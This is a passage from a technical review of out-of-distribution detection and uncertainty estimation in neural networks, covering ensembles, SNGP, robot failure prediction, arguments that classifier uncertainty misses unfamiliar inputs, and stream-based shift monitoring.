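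Later methods improve on the baseline, but not in every case. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens the gap between the softmax scores of normal and changed images. In its headline result, ODIN cut the FPR@95, the share of changed images that pass as normal, from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a network trained on photographs of house numbers was shown photographs of animals and vehicles. ODIN let 67% of them pass as normal, against 22% for the MSP baseline.

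### Deep ensembles

A single network may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, but disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks can still reveal the problem. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks of the same design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples.

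Training pushes every network towards the right answer on the training examples, so the networks should agree there. Nothing pushes them towards the same answer elsewhere. Two simple curves show the effect. Suppose the training data are three points at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, and two models fit them with

$$f(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2).$$

Both models fit all three points exactly. They differ by 0.375 at $x = 1.5$, which lies between the points, and by 60 at $x = 5$, which lies well outside them. Someone who had the two models but not the data could tell from this disagreement that $x = 5$ was outside the data.

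Neural networks aren't polynomials, and the argument doesn't guarantee that they will diverge, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. The entropy of the averaged output rose as they added networks. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation. It runs one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units, and its entropy stayed near zero for some letters. They found the same pattern with networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. An ensemble trained only on photographs of dogs also became more uncertain about other subjects as it grew.

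The digit networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An ensemble gives no warning when a new class closely resembles an old one.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also mixed digits and letters and accepted only predictions above a confidence threshold. The ensemble's accepted predictions were much more accurate than those of dropout. The researchers suggest that a system could hand the remaining cases to a person or a simpler model. Trapp's adaptation manager would do something similar with a high uncertainty value.

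Five networks need five times the memory and computation of one, which is a serious drawback in a car. They may also share a weakness. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member is confident far from the training data, the ensemble will be too.

### Distance-aware models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may classify a deer as a car with high confidence. Liu and colleagues explain why this happens. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of these features. Its confidence depends on how far the image's features lie from the boundaries. If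 a deer's features lie far from the boundary on the "car" side, the classifier gives "car" a high probability, however little the deer resembles any car in the training data.

Liu and colleagues call a model *distance-aware* if its uncertainty $u(x)$ grows with the distance between the input and the training data:

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $d$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training examples and $v$ is an increasing function. They also prove that such a model needs to be uncertain in a particular way. Suppose nothing is known about the right answers outside the familiar domain, and the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case. If $\pi$ is the probability that the input belongs to the familiar domain and there are $K$ classes, the best output is

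$$p(y \mid x) = \pi\, p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + (1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

The model should rely on its learned prediction to the extent that the input is familiar, and otherwise spread its probability evenly across the classes. With two classes, a learned probability of 0.99 and a familiarity weight of $\pi = 0.1$, the output is $0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.549$. This rule is the best theoretical support for Trapp's expectation, because under it a well-designed component *should* become uncertain in an unfamiliar context. Assuming the worst case is cautious, though, and Liu and colleagues note that an even spread makes less sense for a pickup truck when the network already has a class for trucks.

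Their method, the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), changes an ordinary network in two places. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance is small near the training data and grows with distance from them. This layer measures distance between features, so it cannot distinguish an image of a deer from one of a car if the earlier layers map both to nearly the same features, a problem Liu and colleagues call feature collapse. SNGP therefore also limits how far each earlier layer can stretch or squeeze the distance between two inputs.

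The output layer produces a mean and a variance for each logit instead of a single number. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP by default uses the variance to rescale the logit, which avoids repeated sampling. With two classes, the softmax reduces to a function of one logit $z$, and a standard approximation gives

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z'}}, \qquad z' = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}},$$

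where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\pi$ is now the usual 3.14. Suppose that the deer gets a logit of 5 for "car" against "not a car". An ordinary network stops there and outputs $1/(1+e^{-5}) = 0.993$. If the variance is 100 because the deer lies far from every training example, the divisor is $\sqrt{1+39.3} = 6.35$. The logit shrinks to 0.79 and the probability to about 0.69.

| Variance $\sigma^2$ | Rescaled logit | Probability of "car" |
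|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.687 |

The model still predicts "car", because dividing the logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, but a threshold of 0.9 on the MSP would now flag the deer. As the variance grows further, the probability approaches 0.5, which is the even split that is best under the worst-case argument.

In the textbook Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues describe, the variance levels off at 1 far from the data, and a variance of 1 lowers the probability only to 0.986. Engineers must therefore choose a scale at which unfamiliar inputs noticeably lower the confidence, or set a threshold on the variance itself.

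*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network. SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and OOD detection with little more computation than running one network once. Nitsch and colleagues also wanted a method that needs little enough computation to run in a car. They calculate the centre and spread of each class from the training data, then measure how far a new object lies from the centre of its predicted class. A large distance would trigger a safe fallback.

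Distance and softmax scores complement each other. Kaur and colleagues demonstrated this with two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of outliers. A distance measure caught only the cluster far from all the data, while the MSP caught outliers near the boundary between the classes. They then combined two measures of each type, using a small sample of changed images to set the weights. In one test, they showed house numbers to a network trained on small photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The MSP rejected 32% of the house numbers, a distance measure rejected 53% and the combination rejected 83%. The test classes sometimes resembled the familiar ones, such as butterflies for a network trained on birds. With one network design, the combination rejected only 32% of these, slightly fewer than the MSP alone.

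### Predicting when a robot will fail

These tests mostly measure whether a detector can separate changed inputs from normal ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) comes closer to testing whether uncertainty reveals trouble with the task. It studies models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The main model outputs movements without probabilities, so it has no MSP, and training several such large models for an ensemble would be expensive.

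Lee and Har instead make four copies of the model and add small random changes to each copy's weights. The original and the four copies predict the next ten movements from the same observation. The uncertainty is the variance between the five predictions, averaged over all the movements and then over the last five time steps. The robot carries out only the original model's prediction. Small changes to the weights should make little difference in situations where the training data make clear what to do, but may lead to quite different movements in situations the data cover poorly.

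The closest alternative keeps the weights fixed and samples several sequences of movements from a single model. These samples may differ even when the situation resembles the model's training data, because a robot can often grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right.

Lee and Har compared the methods on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They tested three kinds of shift, each in four sets of tasks:

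- Position: objects lie in new places.
- Environment: the scene looks different, but the task is the same.
- Object: things have a new colour, texture or size.

The robot made 500 attempts in each of the twelve sets, or 6,000 in all, and its success rate ranged from 97.8% down to 11.0%. The AUROC here is the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one *under the same shift*. A detector that merely recognised the shift would get no credit for it. Averaging the published results over the four sets for each kind of shift gives:

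| Method | Position | Environment | Object | All twelve sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.866 |
| Entropy of sampled hand positions | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.843 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| Novelty, by prediction error | 0.723 | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Novelty, by distance to clusters | 0.596 | 0.689 | 0.589 | 0.625 |

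All three measures of uncertainty did better on average than both measures of novelty, as the argument from task difficulty implies. The measure based on changing the weights did better than the variance of sampled movements in every set. Its lead over the entropy of hand positions is less convincing, since each did better in six of the twelve sets. Its worst result was 0.640, in a set with moved objects where the robot failed in 79% of attempts, so the signal was weak in one of the sets where it would have been most useful.

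On average, the new method detected a failure 55.65% of the way through the attempt, compared with 49.34% for the variance of sampled movements. The averages include only the failures each method detected and exclude sets where that method missed too many failures or raised too many false alarms, so they cover different sets. In one case, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training. The score crossed the threshold before the attempt failed, which would have left time to stop the robot.

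The results were somewhat different on a real robot. Lee and Har trained it to put a green cup in a box, then gave it a black cup, and it failed in 20 of 50 attempts. Uncertainty measured by changing the weights had an AUROC of 0.862, and uncertainty measured by the variance of sampled movements had one of 0.803, but novelty measured by prediction error reached 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely related when a robot has only one task. Uncertainty may therefore have the greatest advantage over novelty in systems that encounter a lot of harmless variety, such as cars on public roads.

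The method needs no further training, but the size of the change to the weights has to be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real robot's tuning data fell to 0.400, worse than guessing. Lee and Har tuned the value using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup, so somebody had to collect failures before the system went into use.

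### A simulation that can check itself

The fallback is unusually simple in physics when researchers use neural networks as *surrogates*, fast replacements for slow simulations. If the surrogate's uncertainty is high, the program can run the original simulation instead, and a false alarm wastes only computing time.

In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a surrogate for the molecular part of a fluid simulation. The surrogate has two stages. An autoencoder compresses the state of the fluid, and a second network predicts how the compressed state will develop. They trained the surrogate on the swirling flow behind a cylinder, then tested it on three increasingly severe changes: a distant region of the same flow, a much simpler flow between two plates, and random numbers.

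With the autoencoder alone, an ensemble of six networks had an AUROC of 0.952 for the mildest change and 1.000 for the other two. A Gaussian process, which measures distance in the compressed data, scored between 0.998 and 1.000. In the full surrogate, the Gaussian process scored 1.000 for all three changes, but the ensemble fell to between 0.541 and 0.720. Ebert and colleagues attribute the ensemble's lower scores to training all the second-stage networks on the output of one autoencoder and then pairing them with other autoencoders. The members therefore probably disagreed even on normal data.

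These are some of the best figures for any method, but the test conditions were favourable. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings partly by how well it separated the changed test data, so changes they had not tried might be harder to detect. They used only five runs for each dataset. The Gaussian process also reacted most strongly to the simple flow between plates, and Ebert and colleagues warn that it may flag flows that the surrogate predicts well. It would then be measuring novelty and would raise the same false alarms that uncertainty was supposed to avoid.

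The results depended heavily on the choice of method. A Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the training error around the final weights, had an AUROC below 0.05 on the flow between plates, meaning it almost always assigned lower uncertainty to the changed flow than to the normal one. An engineer who reads only that a component "detects high uncertainty" cannot tell which result to expect.

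### What must hold for the signal to work

These methods can respond to a change only if it alters the network's features. If a pedestrian in fog produces the same features as an empty road, a single network will give the same answer with the same confidence, and a distance-aware last layer will not flag the input as unusual. An ensemble has several sets of features, so the pedestrian may alter one member's features but not the others'. However, all the members were trained on the same data, so they may share the same failure.

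SNGP is designed to prevent this, but its guarantee is weak in a deep network. Liu and colleagues consider networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If no correction can stretch distances by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, each layer preserves at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the distance between two inputs. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten layers, the guaranteed share is $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth. The guarantee also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, and most networks compress their input. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, and a proof shows that networks with ReLU units, a common type, can even become more confident far from the data. Critics also object that epistemic uncertainty does not measure unfamiliarity, however well a model estimates it.

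The threshold must also still work after the context changes, but engineers can set it only with data they already have. Calibration on those data may not hold afterward. Henne and colleagues warn that a calibrated network is no longer well calibrated on inputs that differ too much from its training data.

Lee and Har set their threshold using 50 successful simulated attempts under normal conditions. They took the highest score from each attempt and used the second highest of these 50 scores as the threshold. If later attempts come from the same conditions, a successful one has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and it no longer holds when the conditions change, which is when the manager needs the alarm.

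They then used the same threshold under every shift and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. Changing the weights averaged 0.760. A measure can rank failures above successes well and still work poorly as an alarm at a fixed threshold. For example, in one set of tasks with altered objects, the entropy of sampled hand positions had an AUROC of 0.848, so some threshold would have separated failures from successes fairly well. With the threshold from normal conditions, its balanced accuracy was 0.537.

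## The case that uncertainty answers a different question

A classifier that has learned to distinguish cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. In *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025), Li and colleagues use this example to argue that nobody should expect such a classifier to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between "cat" and "dog", and an aeroplane can make that choice easy. The work is a position paper published at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but it supports its argument with many experiments.

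Splitting $P(x,y)$ into $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ makes the objection more precise. A classifier learns to approximate $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose two hospitals treat different patients, but a given scan calls for the same diagnosis at both. Only $P(x)$ differs between the hospitals, so the ideal classifier is the same for both. A child's scan may be routine at one hospital and unheard of at the other, but the ideal classifier is equally uncertain about it at both, so its uncertainty contains no information about which scans are unusual.

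Unlike an ideal classifier, a real one often behaves differently on inputs for which it had few training examples. Ensembles and distance-aware models are designed to exploit this difference. Li and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training makes it dependable.

### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

An uncertainty threshold raises a false alarm when a normal input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. They used existing human annotations to pick out these images, which come from the same distribution as the training data, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Neural networks' uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

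The threshold also misses changed inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its confidence in labelling dogs as trucks covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate them. They also tested 14 larger networks on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, a collection of plants and animals, and a collection of textures. With the MSP as the score, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%. Three other scores calculated from the logits averaged more than 60%. On striped textures, all the scores did about as well as guessing.

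A detector that guesses at random has an FPR@95 of 95%, because it accepts changed inputs as often as normal ones. An average of 66.5% is much better than chance, but two thirds of the changed images still pass as normal. The miss rate also depends heavily on the network. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP missed 83.2% of changed images with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest. Using the largest logit instead of the MSP reduced the larger network's miss rate to 44.8%.

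Li and colleagues found even worse results with language. They used a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences from image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no better than guessing. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, their table gives 82.6% to 88.4%, although their text puts it above 92%.

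The SNLI result is weaker evidence against uncertainty than it appears. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so BART's confidence may be high because the model can still do the task. FPR@95 counts every confident answer on SNLI as a miss, even when the answer is correct.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments on popular datasets, comparing monitors by out-of-distribution detection did not identify the one that caught errors best. By their standard, it may be right to flag an ambiguous ImageNet photograph, since the network is more likely to misclassify it.

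*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of how far the two standards can diverge. It finds that when networks are trained on data with some wrong labels, the normal images they misclassify overlap with OOD images in uncertainty. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of those misclassified images. Both standards count the dogs labelled as trucks as a failure, but they treat these low-confidence mistakes differently. An OOD benchmark penalises a detector for flagging them, whereas the flags might well be useful to an adaptation manager.

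A manager can also wait for more than one input. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, a detector flags about 5 normal images in 100. With an FPR@95 of 66.5%, it flags about 33 changed images in 100, so a lasting change could stand out clearly even though the detector misses most changed images. Consecutive frames from a car's camera resemble each other, so 100 frames provide less evidence than 100 unrelated photographs. Where the score is no better than chance, as on SNLI, the detector flags 5 inputs in 100 both before and after the change, so waiting does not help.

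### What the features leave out

Distance measures do not use the label probabilities, but they do use the network's features, which are trained only to tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to an accuracy of 95%. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the network had never needed to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from each class relative to the spread of that class, had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

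To estimate how much of this error any detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of images labeled as normal or OOD. No real detector has that information about an unforeseen change. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible and calculate it as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC. For ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error was over 5% even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data, and it fell only very slowly as the networks grew.

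Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular change. When Li and colleagues reduced the features to the 32 to 256 directions that worked best on a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average across four networks. However, those directions made detection worse on the other OOD datasets, so an engineer who does not know which change is coming cannot choose the best directions in advance.

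Calling what the oracle measures "irreducible" may be too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier that uses only the features just before the output layer. Earlier layers may contain information that the last one discards. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) finds that the overlap between normal and OOD images grows at the final layer. It adds information about how an image's features develop through all the layers to three existing distance-based detectors, which lowered the FPR@95 in 150, 139 and 135 of 160 comparisons respectively. At least some of the missed changes therefore result from which layers the detectors use.

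In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and mostly supports them. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a classifier trained with OOD labels, much like the oracle, had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to normal data matched it, but the size of the gap varied greatly. When a network trained on posts from other online discussion groups was given posts from one about Apple hardware, the labelled classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. When a network trained on scanned documents other than memos was given memos, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the labelled classifier 0.985.

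Balachandran also traced one poor result to a mistake in the benchmark. A detector that measures how an output responds when parts of the network are masked had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but they were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. A poor score can therefore reflect a flaw in the benchmark as well as a limit of the method.

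### More data and less disagreement

Researchers often propose epistemic uncertainty as the principled answer to these problems, since several plausible models should disagree about anything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement also depends on how much normal data the models have. With unlimited data on cats and dogs, only one model remains plausible and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, but that model is still bad at recognising that an aeroplane is neither.

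The rescaled logit used by SNGP shows the effect in numbers. A simpler Bayesian method uses the same formula, with the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features for an input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights, a measure of how uncertain those weights are. With 100 times as much data, $\Sigma$ typically shrinks by a factor of about 100. In the deer example, the variance would fall from 100 to 1, which raises the probability of "car" from 0.687 to 0.986. The deer then passes a threshold of 0.9, although it is no more familiar than it was before.

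Li and colleagues observed this when they used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty in a last layer that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection worsened towards the level of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

However, the variance can stay high for some inputs even as the training set grows. If an unfamiliar input activates a feature that no training image activates, the training images provide no information about that feature's weight, no matter how many there are, so the weight's variance stays high. Consistent with this, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew but rose considerably on test data far from the training set. The Gaussian process that SNGP approximates also keeps a high variance far from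 the training data, regardless of how much data there is. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for a model of fixed size whose data determine all its weights.

Model size causes a separate problem. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models, sometimes even when training data are scarce. Theory predicts the opposite, because a large model with little data should leave many possibilities open. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider, their epistemic uncertainty also collapsed, both on digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers. The AUROC for detecting OOD inputs could still rise slightly, as it did, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The paper also notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found much worse detection in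 wider networks trained on small photographs. Even where the ranking improves, a larger network's scores may never reach a threshold that engineers set for a smaller one.

Despite these limits, isolating the epistemic part of uncertainty can help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) studies lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distances around a car. In one scene, an ensemble's total uncertainty was high along the border between pavement and vegetation, where the right label is ambiguous, but the ensemble completely missed the actual unknown object, a placard. The paper's own measure of epistemic uncertainty followed unknown objects much more closely. On the test data, it had an AUROC of 0.911 and an FPR@95 of 40%, which is still a high error rate.

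### Training a network to be uncertain

Engineers can also train a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. *Outlier exposure* does this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]}_{\text{give the right label}} + \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]}_{\text{spread probability evenly}}.$$

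Here $\ell$ measures how far the output $f(x)$ is from a target, $u$ assigns the same probability to every class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of small photographs, with and without exposure to outliers from other classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. They then tested both versions on covariate shifts, including other collections of the same classes and 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, snow and blur. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these by over 10 percentage points. A system that used outlier exposure to detect new objects would therefore become worse at recognising the classes it was trained on in bad weather.

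Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, offer a theoretical explanation. Let $R$ be the average outlier loss, the second term above without $\alpha$. They prove a lower bound on the error under covariate shift:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\,(R - \ln K)} - 2d,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $K$ is the number of classes. $R$ reaches its minimum, $\ln K$, when the network spreads its probability evenly over all outliers. Training pushes $R$ towards that minimum, which makes the square root shrink and raises the lowest error the network can achieve. The distance $d$ measures how differently networks of this kind can treat outliers and shifted normal images. If $d$ is large, the bound is too low to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is usually limited, because outliers are so varied that some of them will resemble familiar objects under unusual conditions.

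They think this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Their method separates the uncertainty due to new classes from other uncertainty, and trains only the uncertainty due to new classes to rise on outliers. They report that it matches the best detectors without losing accuracy under covariate shift. Like ordinary outlier exposure, it still needs outliers to train on.

Those outliers have to resemble the ones that will turn up later. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added "unknown" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A carmaker that collects plenty of outliers still cannot be sure that they resemble the next unforeseen change.

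Li and colleagues see a deeper conflict between making a network robust to a change and expecting its output to reveal that change. Let $T$ be a change such as the addition of fog. A network $f$ is perfectly invariant to fog if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

Any uncertainty score $s$ calculated from the output must then satisfy $s(f(T(x))) = s(f(x))$, so the score is the same with and without fog. Engineers work towards this equality by adding foggy images to the training data and by using network designs that recognise an object wherever it appears in the image.

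If the network is invariant to fog and still correct, it doesn't need to adapt for its own task. Other parts of the car may have to adapt, as the braking parameters do on ice.

Partial invariance is more dangerous because accuracy can fall without confidence falling too. Fog may change the features that carry the pedestrian's outline but leave the features that determine confidence almost intact. Ordinary training on clear images does not constrain how fast confidence falls relative to accuracy in fog.

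### Modelling the inputs themselves

If the trouble is that a classifier learns only $P(y \mid x)$, an obvious alternative is to model $P(x)$ and flag inputs with a low probability density. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can estimate this density or something close to it. Li and colleagues argue that the density is the wrong quantity too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ comes from the changed distribution are proportional to

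$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{changed})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})},$$

and a density model provides only the denominator.

They illustrate this with normal data drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and changed data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal data is centred on 0. Flagging the points it gives a low density yields an AUROC of only 0.855, because this also flags normal points far to the left. A badly wrong model, centred extremely far to the left, gives a lower density the further right a point lies. Its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible here, but it beats the correct model only because the change happened to be to the right.

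The density also depends on details that may have nothing to do with the change. Suppose the training data contains as many dogs as cats, but the dogs are split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds assigns a much lower density to an ordinary dog than to an ordinary cat. This difference is irrelevant to detecting animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

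Large image generators have similar trouble. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a model that learns to restore images from noise, and used its restoration error as the score. The score failed badly at detecting textures, which the model often restored accurately without having trained on them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also reject density alone and defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. But the ratio requires a model of the changed data, which brings back the problem of choosing outliers for a change nobody has foreseen.

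### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks become more confident as an input moves away from the training data, for a mathematical reason that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, every layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. The whole network then reduces to a single affine function,

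$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ is a matrix and $a$ a list of constants. Each pattern of active units has its own $V$ and $a$, and applies in a region of the input space with flat sides. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. It can enter each region only once, so it must eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From there on the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, and the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is

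$$\alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the row of $V$ for class $i$. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing gap into near-certainty.

Suppose there are two classes, the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, and the constants cancel. The confidence at distance $r$ is then $1/(1+e^{-0.5r})$:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
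| 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

A detector that flags low confidence would be more likely to flag the nearest of these points than the farthest. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, since two classes with identical rows could stay tied however far away the point is. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and under it the result holds for almost every direction.

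*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to ensembles and to changes in a single feature, such as one of a patient's blood values. It assumes that every entry of $V$ is non-zero in the final region for each network in the ensemble. Under this assumption, four measures of uncertainty each approach a fixed value as the feature grows: the MSP, the entropy of the averaged output, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and mutual information (the epistemic part of the entropy).

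The fixed value can be high. Suppose each of five networks is certain of its answer. If all five choose "healthy", the ensemble's uncertainty is zero. If three choose "healthy" and two choose "pneumonia", the averaged output is (0.6, 0.4), and its entropy of 0.673 nats is entirely epistemic. A sensible threshold would flag that patient. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't show that every ensemble misses every remote input. Ulmer and Cinà note that the final level seems to depend on how much the networks disagree.

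The theorem also has limited relevance to cameras. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly apply to images. Fog doesn't multiply every pixel by the same number either. The argument matters more for measurements without a natural limit. If a laboratory switches units and a blood value becomes a thousand times larger, a ReLU classifier may give a diagnosis with very high confidence. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their result covers discrete features, such as a patient's blood group, or networks with GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

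Several methods avoid this runaway confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) treats the weights as uncertain. Doing so for only the last layer can be enough, and it adds little computation. The standard deviation of the logit then grows in proportion to distance, as the logit itself does. If the standard deviation in the example above grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the rescaled logit approaches $0.5/(0.5\sqrt{\pi/8}) = 1.60$, and the confidence levels off at 0.83 instead of 1.

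This protection weakens as the training set grows. With about 25 times as much data, the standard deviation would typically be five times smaller, and the confidence would level off at 0.9997. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig add a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This variance eventually grows faster than the logit, so the model becomes maximally uncertain far away.

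Distance-aware models fall outside the theorem for a similar reason, and Ulmer and Cinà list them among the possible solutions. Hein and colleagues prove that one simple type, the radial basis function network, spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes once an input is far enough from all the training examples. Such guarantees help only if the changed input is far from the training examples as the model measures distance, and the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats were not far away by that measure.

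## The case for testing streams of inputs for harmful change

A car that drives into fog usually stays in it for minutes, and its camera produces hundreds of images in that time. Many researchers who study distribution shift therefore argue that a monitor should evaluate a stream of inputs together. Only a stream can reveal a change in proportions, such as a move to mostly night-time driving. Pooling images also helps when the signal in each one is too weak to act on.

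The same researchers want an alarm only when the change is harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change but the model should do as well as before, because its training data contain many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data would be harmful. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would also cause a harmful shift, though it would change the risk at a given age rather than the patients' ages.

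Harmless shifts also occur in practice. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that the inputs to a model for tissue images could shift without reducing its performance. An indicator based on the model's confidence tracked drops in performance more directly than a test of the inputs did.

### What a batch of inputs adds

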